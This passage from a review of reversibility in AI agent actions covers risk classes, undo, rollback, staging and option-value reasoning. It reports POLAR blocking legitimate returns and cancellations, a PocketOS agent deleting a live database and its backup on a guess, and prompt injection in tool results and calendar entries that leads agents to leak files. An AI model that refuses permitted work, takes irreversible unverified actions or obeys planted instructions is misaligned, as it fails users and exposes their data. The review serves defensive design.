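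Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, the average scores of the four weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18, with Qwen3-8B going from 0.351 to 0.462, but the two strongest models did worse. Across all three companies, scores improved in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. The largest loss was in retail, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

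The record of blocked calls suggests a reason. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, 910 because it found no way to undo the action and 833 because the action would affect the outside world. In retail, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately request.

It isn't clear that the catalogue caused the airline gains either. The airline catalogue contains no T1 relations, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to T1, it refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full catalogue in the same set of tests, presumably because the right response to many airline requests is to change nothing. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR's main proven advantage is that each refusal comes with a reason a person can check.

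The three schemes disagree about the shop's calls.

| Call | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | R0 | Idempotent | No entry needed |
| Edit a private file, with a saved copy | R1 | Reversible | T1 |
| Issue a refund | R2 or R3 | Compensable, or irreversible once settled | T3 or T5 |
| Give a colleague access | R3 | Reversible | T1 |
| Email a customer | R4 | Compensable | T5 |

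The sharpest disagreement is over how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. That makes sense for judging whether the agent can still finish a revised task. But a correction does not undo what readers did before it arrived, so R4 is the better class for preventing side effects.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They rate 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything are R4. The ratings are draft judgements made with AI assistance, not measurements of what happened when agents used the tools.

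Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and assigned a class to 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The 51% match rate is also a poor estimate for the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives a match rate of about 74%.

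The disagreement over R1 is more worrying than the average. Of the 31 tools the draft labeled R1, Sufi kept only one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Under the suggested policy, the draft labels would let an agent use all 31 without asking, but the reviewed labels would let it use only one. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three requirements for restoration.

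The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules. But Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show that the program follows them, not that the rules are right.

### The tools' own safety hints

Many tools already carry safety labels. Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's maker attach four yes-or-no hints.

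| Hint | What it indicates | If the maker leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

A tool without hints is treated as dangerous by default, but a malicious server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore tells developers to ignore the hints for safety purposes unless they trust the server, and to rely on firm controls such as sandboxes for guarantees. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the original review how a program could use a hint that can't be trusted.

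Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools become R0, and all other open-world tools become R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones become R3 and non-destructive ones become R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint covers compensation. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 got a different class from the hints than from the registry, higher in 85 cases and lower in 33.

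Many of those differences would not affect whether the agent needs approval. For 41 tools, the hints would require approval where the registry would not. For another 20, the hints would let the agent act without approval where the registry requires it. Ten of those 20 are marked read-only, but the registry rates them R4. The registry's labels are drafts, so some of these differences may be errors in the registry rather than in the hints.

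Most software ignores the destructive hint. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive changed nothing, because the software either prompted the user before every such call or never did. Among pairings of destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group, 60.7% had no enforced human approval by default. Requiring approval for every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive would reduce that share to 5.4%, but it would also increase prompts for tools that look dangerous but are not, from 32.5% of pairs to 82.6%.

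Even if tool makers used the hints better, the hints would not show which action could reverse a call, who may take it or how long it remains possible. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 MCP tools and found that makers use the hints widely. It also lists the information a program would need to rule out eight kinds of failure, such as paying an invoice twice after a lost confirmation, but the hints cannot fully express any of it.

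### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi's gate also tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats a call that could send data out as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination in advance. Waghmare and Sufi applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see what it would have stopped. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The other 1,209 were benign.

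The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack-linked actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| The session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate's entire gain over the simple write rule came from treating web page fetches as possible leaks. A fetch can leak data because the address itself can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetches as ordinary reads, the gate stopped 18 actions, the same as the write rule. They do not claim that the gate would stop every attack.

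The gate was expected to reduce approval requests in benign runs, but it did not. Either rule would have triggered about 1.6 requests per run. An R1 label can prevent a request only if the agent changes something restorable, and only one file edit in the benign runs met the conditions for a saved copy. A replay also can't show what would have happened after a refusal, since a real agent might have found another way to proceed.

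### What sorting single calls misses

Calls that are acceptable one at a time can do damage together. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight for a trip that won't take place. In another example, an agent reserves a room, sends invitations that name it, and then releases the room. A classifier would label the release harmless if its input didn't include the invitations.

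POLAR gives a group of calls the score of its weakest call, so a hundred rebookings at 0.855 get the same score as one, even if their fees add up to a serious loss. A budget for R2 actions catches this if it covers the total and not just each action.

Some combinations also expose data. The Model Context Protocol blog post describes an attack that hides instructions in a calendar entry when the agent can both read the calendar and run code on the user's computer. Reading the entry is R0, yet it can lead the agent to send private files to the attacker. The session-aware gate partly addresses this by becoming stricter after the agent has read something.

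Even a single call can have a hidden effect if another system automatically acts on the result. Suppose the shop's accounts system pays every supplier marked "approved" in a spreadsheet. The agent rates an edit to the spreadsheet R1 because the file is private and has a saved copy, but restoring that copy would not reverse the payments. The classifier cannot find such links, so the operator has to trace which systems read each file before allowing an R1 label.

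A correct label can also go out of date. When Railway extended its 48-hour undo window to the programming interface, the right class for the same deletion may have changed. Removing an undo window would be more dangerous, because the agent would keep treating deletions as recoverable when they no longer were. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, recommends that developers update the description whenever they change the code, and that the description disclose side effects. Operators could go further and return a tool to R4 after every update until someone has checked it.

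The hardest disagreement is over notifications. Waghmare and Sufi rate a call R4 if its purpose is to tell outsiders something. If a notification is incidental, they rate only the underlying change. Cancelling a client meeting could therefore be R1 or R2 because the agent can put the meeting back, even though the calendar emails the client at once. A reviewer who counts the email would choose R4. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

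The stricter reading fits the client's situation better, because the client learns of the cancellation and may give the slot away whether or not the email was the purpose of the call. But if every notification counted, much ordinary office work would be R4, and the agent would have to ask constantly. Some calendars let the organiser cancel without emailing the guests, and a rule based on the call's arguments could give that form of the call a lower class. The client would then still believe the meeting was happening, which is also a side effect.

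## Building in undo, staging and rollback

An action belongs in R1, the class for changes an agent can undo exactly, only if somebody has built a way to undo it. Engineers have four main mechanisms for limiting irreversible damage, each suited to a different kind of action.

| Mechanism | How it works | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Software saves a copy of something just before the agent changes it | Files, settings and records that the operator controls |
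| Compensation | Each step has a matching action that makes up for it | Bookings, orders and payments in other organisations' systems |
| Staging | An action waits as a draft, or for a set delay, before it takes effect | Emails, publications and other things that nobody can recall |
| Recoverable deletion | The system hides or moves an item and destroys it only after a set period | Deletions that people may take a while to notice |

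### Snapshots before a change

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can only propose tool calls. A separate program checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. Before this program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a layer called Chronicle saves a full copy. It also records the action that prompted the copy, the time and the program's decision. The user can restore the earlier state with a rollback command. The agent has no access to the copies, so it cannot destroy a file and its backup together, as an agent seems to have done at PocketOS.

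By default, Chronicle keeps at most 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. If an agent overwrites 150 files in an afternoon and Chronicle discards the oldest copies first, the originals of the first 50 files are gone by evening.

Chronicle, as described, covers less than Fokou's principle that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible". The principle includes database writes, but the account of Chronicle mentions only files and configurations. The checker examines the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so Chronicle presumably can't tell which files to copy before the script deletes them. It also can't reverse calls to other companies' services, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted through Railway's interface.

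The evaluation does not show whether recovery works. Fokou sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checker, as if an attacker had taken over the agent, and the checker blocked 277. One of the three that got through deleted a temporary file. Chronicle is meant for cases like this, but the results do not report any attempt to restore the file.

### Rolling back a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made rollback automatic and measured whether it helped. STRATUS is a team of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, one diagnoses it, one attempts a repair, and one undoes the repair if it makes things worse. To judge that, STRATUS gives each state s of the service a severity score:

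μ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts, and a total outage scores infinity. STRATUS records the state, lets the repair agent run up to 20 commands, and then recalculates the score. If the score is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

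In one example, the repair agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the service to its earlier state, with severity at 15. In another, the agent moves work off a bad machine and severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. A rule that stopped the agent as soon as severity rose would have prevented this repair.

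STRATUS's undo agent works from a list of every change and the state of the affected object beforehand, reversing the latest change first. STRATUS runs on Kubernetes, a platform that continually adjusts running software to match a written description, so restoring the old description is often enough. STRATUS rejects any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume.

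Chen and colleagues tested three versions, all using the model GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts, no undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo solved three of the thirteen problems, only one more than a single attempt, because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. Retrying with undo solved nine. That is a large difference, though thirteen problems is a small sample. The best competing agent with the same model solved six.

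On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. That result is less convincing because, in eight of the problems, STRATUS restarted the failing components one by one, which happened to remove the planted faults. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

Chen and colleagues also prove that severity never ends up above its starting level after a repair attempt, because any attempt that leaves it higher is undone. Severity therefore cannot creep up over a series of attempts. They assume that undo is exact and that only one agent changes the service at a time. The proof does not cover severity during an attempt. Some customers may have been unable to place orders while severity stood at 30, and the rollback would not recover those orders.

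The score also has no term for lost data. If a repair cleared a disk-space alert by destroying old customer records, severity would fall and STRATUS would keep the repair. The rules against destructive commands should stop this, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not catch every one.

### Compensating for steps already taken

STRATUS can restore a cloud service because it controls the service. A travel agent, human or AI, can't restore an airline's database to its earlier state and has to ask the airline to cancel. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a method for such cases in 1987, which they called Sagas. They split a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pair every step T with a compensating action C. If step j fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

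T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. A company that created a customer account and then issued an invoice to it should cancel the invoice before closing the account. Databases can avoid compensation by making every participant wait until all are ready to commit, but airlines will not hold a seat indefinitely while an agent looks for a hotel.

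*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to agents built on language models. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings: the flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. Suppose the flight out costs $1,100 with a $150 cancellation fee, the Berlin hotel costs $600 with a $30 fee, and the train turns out to be full.

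| Order | Action | Outcome | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₁: book the flight out | Succeeds | |
| 2 | T₂: book the Berlin hotel | Succeeds | |
| 3 | T₃: book the train | Fails | |
| 4 | C₂: cancel the hotel | $570 refund | $30 fee |
| 5 | C₁: cancel the flight | $950 refund | $150 fee |

The agent never books the Cologne hotel or the flight home, so those steps need no compensation. The user has lost $180, has no trip, and may wait days for the refunds. If the agent took the last seat on the flight, another traveller may also have bought a more expensive ticket in the meantime, and that person will get no refund.

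SagaLLM records which bookings in a trip depend on which, so that if a train is full, it can replan only the affected part, perhaps by finding a later train, without cancelling a transatlantic flight. Zhai and colleagues tested a similar idea in experiments on revised requests. One agent went back only as far as the first step that conflicted with the new request, and another undid everything and started again. Their results scored 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, too close to tell apart, but the first agent discarded 0.78 completed steps per run and the second 11.41. Going back only partway did not reduce computing, however, as the first agent processed about 137,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, against 117,000 for the second.

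The agent could also have avoided the loss by trying to book the train first. Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late, and the same reasoning applies to steps with high cancellation fees. Chang and Geng, however, book flights before hotels, because the hotel dates depend on which flights are available. An agent can often satisfy both constraints by checking availability for everything, then booking in order of cancellation fee, lowest first, though the flight may sell out in the meantime.

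Compensation can also fail. Suppose the hotel's website times out during the cancellation, and the agent can't tell whether the request went through. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 fault scenarios across eight business areas, describes the same problem with payments, where an agent that tries again charges the account twice. Checking the booking's status before retrying is safer. The agent can also attach the same unique reference to both requests, if the hotel's system uses references to recognise repeats. If neither works, a person has to take over, and will need the agent's record of its actions.

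SagaLLM keeps that record outside the language model, because models lose track of earlier events. Chang and Geng asked four models to plan how to get friends to a wedding by 3 p.m., then added a 1 p.m. alert that an accident had tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had one friend, Pat, leaving for the airport after 1 p.m., although the original plan had Pat arriving there by 12:40. An agent that made this mistake with bookings might cancel a room it had never reserved or pay for one twice.

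These tests show why an agent needs a log, but not whether SagaLLM's compensations work. All four test problems involved schedules, and nobody booked or cancelled anything. Chang and Geng explain how SagaLLM would handle each disruption, but report no success rate.

### Drafts, delays and recycling bins

Some actions cannot be adequately compensated for afterward, so the only safe time to catch a mistake is before they take effect. An agent can leave an email as a draft for someone to send, or a mail system can hold it for ten minutes before sending it. If nobody checks, the draft stays unsent but the delayed email goes out. A delay is therefore useful only if a person or another program is likely to spot the mistake in time.

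Some tools also offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. STRATUS tells its agents to use one wherever Kubernetes supports it. A dry run catches commands that would fail, but a command that runs without errors can still be a mistake.

Staging can mislead an agent about what its actions have done. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. It deletes 40 GB of old files, but the system only stages the deletion. The agent checks the disk, finds it as full as before, and picks another 40 GB to delete. Or suppose the agent emails a supplier, gets no reply, and concludes that the supplier isn't interested, when the email is still in the drafts folder.

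The disk problem is fairly easy to fix. The tool can return a message saying that the deletion is waiting for approval and how much space will be free afterwards. The supplier problem is harder because no tool can predict the supplier's reply, so the agent has to put off any step that depends on it. Staged actions also go out of date. An email that quotes Tuesday's price may be wrong by the time someone releases it on Thursday, so the system should check the facts again at release.

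Recoverable deletion lets the agent carry on, because the item disappears from view at once. But the item can be restored only for a limited time, which may run out before anyone notices the deletion, as with the calendar agent's deleted meeting notes.

A longer limit conflicts with privacy, because a company that is asked to erase a customer's data still has it if a copy remains in a bin or snapshot. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a related problem in which deleting a record from an agent's memory often leaves its contents in summaries the agent wrote earlier. Operators therefore need a separate procedure for erasure requests that clears the bins, snapshots and summaries.

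### When someone else has edited the file

Restoring an exact copy of the earlier state can still be a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi edited a file on an agent's behalf, in some cases added a later edit by a colleague, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's work. Each test gave the same result on all four versions of the file they tried.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Three-way merge |
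|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | Stops, colleague's edit kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit erased | Stops, colleague's edit kept | Stops, colleague's edit kept |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It reverses the agent's changes where nobody has since touched the same text, and leaves the rest for a person to resolve. Restoring the whole file is simpler, but it erased the colleague's later edits in all eight tests that included them.

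The same thing happened in a database where an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also destroyed the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have passed. A test of an undo function should therefore also check that later work survives.

Undo also had unexpected results in two cases involving Git, the version-tracking program. The tool that makes a commit, which is a recorded set of changes, has a documented undo that worked for ordinary commits. But when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Without them, Git would treat the next commit as an ordinary one. In the second case, a colleague had committed after the agent. The undo steps back by one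 commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

The results also depended on the software. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and then reopened it.

| Where the draft was | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Recovered | Recovered | Lost |
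| Rich-text editor, unsaved | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Text box on a page that saves every change locally | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |

The browsers' settings and the testing methods differed too, so the browser may not be the only reason for the differences.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in general. They also made the changes one after another. In practice, a colleague may edit a file while the undo is running, which could cause even the guarded methods to fail. STRATUS may have this problem too, because its lock controls only its own agents. If an engineer changed a setting during a repair, the undo agent could overwrite that change.

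### What rollback cannot reach

Because rollback cannot recall an email or any other disclosure, Fokou recommends that people approve irreversible actions on outside systems beforehand.

Restoring an agent after a crash can make it repeat actions it has already taken. Many systems save checkpoints of an agent's conversation and progress so that it can resume where it left off. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's internal state, which software can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which software can only partly roll back. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays an invoice and crashes. After the restart it has no record of the payment, so it pays again. It can send emails or place orders twice in the same way.

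The remedy is to log external effects somewhere that the checkpoint doesn't overwrite, and to have the agent check the log before it repeats anything. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent may retry after a restore.

Few researchers have worked on undo, staging or rollback for AI agents. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving information. The 27 include three different abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe the last is rarer still. Their survey covers only research, so it doesn't show how many deployed agents have an undo function. *Advancements in Cloud-Native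 Systems* (2026), a review of reliability methods, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It finds only one study of agent applications in live use.

### What undo costs, and whether it breeds carelessness

STRATUS took 812 seconds per problem on AIOpsLab, compared with 223 for the best competing agent, and cost about four times as much. Most of the extra time presumably went to repeated attempts rather than undo, since retrying without undo took even longer. STRATUS also uses a lock that makes its agents take turns, which would slow down a larger team.

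The amount of storage needed depends on what the agent changes. If it rewrites a 200 MB file 50 times a day, keeping a full copy of each version for 30 days takes 300 GB. Chronicle's limit of 100 copies would reduce that to 20 GB but cover only the last two days. Staging takes people's time instead. Reviewing 200 drafts a day at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes.

A more general worry is that being able to undo actions makes agents and users less careful. An agent might try riskier actions if its instructions mention a rollback function, and a user might approve requests without reading them. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. The closest evidence comes from STRATUS, which retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems and at least five times in more than 30%. These retry rates show how often its repairs failed, but not whether it planned them less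 carefully because it could undo them.

Chen and colleagues present bolder repair attempts as an advantage, since the agent can make them without leaving the service worse off. This is reasonable in a test environment, but in a live service customers have to put up with every failed attempt until the rollback finishes.

A simple, direct test would be to give the same agent the same tasks, tell it in half of the runs that it can undo its actions, and compare how many destructive calls it makes on its first attempt. Meanwhile, a worried operator can leave the undo function out of the agent's instructions, because a snapshot layer works whether or not the agent knows about it.

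## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

An agent can often delay an action that it cannot undo. Suppose the calendar agent is about to email 500 clients about a change to their regular meetings. It can send the emails now, hold them for a day in case someone objects, or ask its manager. Economists worked out how to value such a delay in the 1970s, and AI developers now publish guidance on how their models should make this choice.

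### Why an irreversible act needs a stronger case

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the theory in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that its owner could develop now or later. Nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the wilderness. An owner who waits can still build if few people turn out to care, but an owner who builds now can't make the land wild again if many do. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits ignores this difference, so it favours building too often.

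Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even an agent that only maximises average results should require a stronger case for an irreversible act than for a reversible one.

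### A worked example

Suppose sending the emails brings a gain G of 10. With probability p = 0.2, someone has a good objection, and sending the emails then causes a loss L of 40. Waiting a day loses c = 1 and reveals the objection if there is one. In some versions of the task, the agent can also undo the action, which loses u = 3 and gives up the gain.

- Act now, with no undo: G − p · L = 10 − 8 = 2
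- Wait a day, then decide: (1 − p) · G − c = 8 − 1 = 7
- Act now, and undo if someone objects: (1 − p) · G − p · u = 8 − 0.6 = 7.4

If the agent can't undo the action, acting now still passes the ordinary test because it is worth more than never acting, which is worth 0. But waiting is worth 5 more than acting now. If the agent can undo the action, acting first is slightly better than waiting, because the agent loses 3 one time in five instead of 1 every time.

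The table shows how far each number has to move, with the others fixed, to reverse the ranking.

| Number | In the example | Without undo, acting now beats waiting if it is | With undo, waiting beats acting now if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an objection | 0.2 | Below about 0.03 | Above about 0.33 |
| Loss if someone objects | 40 | Below 15 | No effect |
| Gain | 10 | Above 35 | No effect |
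| Cost of waiting | 1 | Above 6 | Below 0.6 |
| Cost of undoing | 3 | Does not apply | Above 5 |

The size of the loss has no effect in the last column because undoing the action prevents the loss. An agent that wrongly treats an action as reversible will therefore ignore how much damage the action could do.

Economists have disagreed about what the premium for waiting measures. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found a similar premium for firms deciding when to invest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this investment premium relates to the 1974 idea of quasi-option value, and he later claimed that the two are equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects that claim and splits the investment premium into the value of new information and the value of postponement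 itself. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly treats quasi-option value as the value of learning and the investment premium as a net figure.

In the email example, the information is worth 6 and postponement is worth −1, so the net premium is 5. Separating the two values matters when a job is urgent. If a day's delay reduced the payoff by 7, the information would still be worth 6, but waiting would be worth only 1 and the agent should send the emails now. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that, for all-or-nothing choices, the value of information in the decision as a whole is an upper limit on quasi-option value. A designer can use this limit as a quick check. If knowing the answer immediately would be worth 6, a delay that reduces the payoff by more than 6 is not worthwhile.

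### When a delay reveals nothing

The example assumes that waiting always brings the objection to light, but an agent that holds 500 emails in a queue nobody reads will learn nothing by the next day. Let q be the chance that the delay reveals an objection if there is one. Each objection discovered in time saves 30, which is the loss of 40 minus the gain of 10 that the agent gives up. Waiting is then worth

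2 + 6q − c

When c is 1, waiting is better than acting now only if q is above 1/6. If q is 0, the agent loses 1 by waiting and gains nothing.

Asking is a way of raising q. If the manager can answer in minutes and would know about every objection, and asking subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, then asking is worth 7.5, slightly more than acting with the option to undo. But clients may have reasons to object that the manager has never heard of. If the manager would know about only half of the objections, asking is worth 4.5.

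Undo has the same weakness, because someone has to notice the problem before the undo window closes. If people notice a share q of objections in time, acting first is worth 2 + 5.4q. Waiting a day is worth 7 if the wait is fully informative, and acting first matches that only if q is about 93%. Being able to undo an action is therefore a weaker reason to go ahead than it looks.

By the same reasoning, the agent should keep waiting only while the expected benefit of another day exceeds the loss from the delay. Suppose each day of waiting loses 1 unit of value and reveals half of the remaining objections. After one day without an objection, the chance that one exists has fallen from 20% to about 11%, and the expected benefit of another day is 1.67 units. After two days without an objection, the chance is about 6% and the expected benefit is only 0.88, so the agent should stop waiting and send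 the emails.

The agent could also learn by acting on a small scale. Suppose it emails 25 of the 500 clients, waits a day for complaints, and emails the rest if none arrive. If gains, losses and the penalty for delay all scale with the number of clients, and at least one of the 25 always complains if there is a problem, this trial is worth 6.75, compared with 1 for holding all 500 emails where nobody can see them. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when people can choose how much to do instead of all or nothing. A trial is a poor idea if one email can do all the damage, for example by revealing a secret.

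All these figures depend on the agent's estimate of p. If the agent believes the chance of an objection is 1% when it is really 20%, it will calculate that acting now is worth 9.6 and waiting only 8.9. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Checking would have taken seconds, so it would have been justified if the agent had doubted its guess even slightly.

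### When not acting is irreversible

Waiting for approval can itself cause permanent damage. An agent that sorts a clinic's incoming test results may find one showing that a patient needs treatment that night. If it leaves the result in a queue for the doctor to approve in the morning, the patient may die. If an agent monitoring a company's servers sees a fault spreading between machines and waits for an engineer to reply, the fault may corrupt the backups before the reply arrives.

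The formula accounts for this by subtracting the expected harm from the value of waiting. If waiting a day carries a 5% chance of a harm of 200, the expected harm is 10, which lowers the value of waiting from 7 to −3. Acting now is still worth 2. In this example, acting now is the better choice whenever the added expected harm exceeds 5.

Economists have faced the same problem. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, and gives the example of a fishing fleet, which its owners cannot easily convert to another use. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because warming is hard to reverse and so is spending on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. When both choices close off options, the 1974 theory no longer favours delay in general, and the decision-maker has to compare what each choice would rule out.

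Often the agent can avoid the dilemma by taking a smaller step. The clinic's agent can telephone the doctor on call instead of treating the result as a routine message. The server agent can disconnect the failing machine, which an engineer can reverse, and leave the repair for later. Designers should plan and authorize these steps in advance. They should also decide, for each task, what the agent does if nobody answers. Doing nothing is a suitable default for deleting old files but not for handling the patient's result, because inaction can itself cause harm, as it can in a moving car.

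### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has long included the idea that people should take extra care over irreversible harm. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of this principle require whoever wants to act to show that the action is safe.

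Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who delays a new drug until its safety is beyond doubt prevents some side effects, but patients who need the drug die while they wait. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle tells them what to do because they notice some risks and overlook others.

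Sunstein is more sympathetic to a narrower principle about irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he accepts the argument from option value, that it can be sensible to give something up to keep choices open. But he warns that irreversible losses often lie on both sides of a decision, and that "irreversible" is ambiguous, since in one sense every act is irreversible because time runs only one way. An agent's designer faces the same problem if every sent message counts as irreversible.

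Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied that Sunstein attacks a version of it that nobody needs to hold. Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, treats the principle as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Drug regulators already require makers to test a drug before selling it, and this has not paralysed medicine. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency test, under which a precaution is unacceptable if the standard of evidence used to justify it would also rule it out. A rule that the clinic's agent must never contact anyone without approval fails this test, because the harm from silence is at least as plausible as the harm from a mistaken call.

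*A Core Precautionary Principle* (Gardiner, 2006) limits the precautionary principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the possible gains matter little compared with the possible losses, and some options have unacceptable outcomes that others avoid. The PocketOS deletion fits these conditions well. The agent could not reliably estimate the chance that the volume was live, deleting it at once gained almost nothing, and checking could not have destroyed anything. The spreading server fault doesn't fit, because waiting could also end in disaster.

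These replies answer Sunstein's main objection, but the principle is no longer enough to decide a case, because someone also has to judge whether the case meets the conditions. For an agent, either a designer makes that judgment in advance or the model makes it while working.

### OpenAI's guidance on side effects

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 tells them to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action in proportion to the task (OpenAI, 2025). A model should avoid bad surprises, which the document describes as lasting negative outcomes that the user might not have intended to allow. It should also prefer approaches that disturb users and other people as little as possible, and that the model can undo without making work for the user.

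Before an irreversible step, the model should consider what would happen if its plan failed or someone shut it down halfway. OpenAI suggests making a backup, completing a dry run successfully, recording what the model did and how to reverse it, and keeping its actions easy for authorised people to follow. If the user's wishes are unclear, the model should minimise the expected irreversible harm from misunderstanding them, which is close to the calculation in the email example.

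In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help clearing out an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotions. The model should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them in bulk. Archiving can be undone, unlike deletion, and it has almost no downside because the user still gets a tidy inbox.

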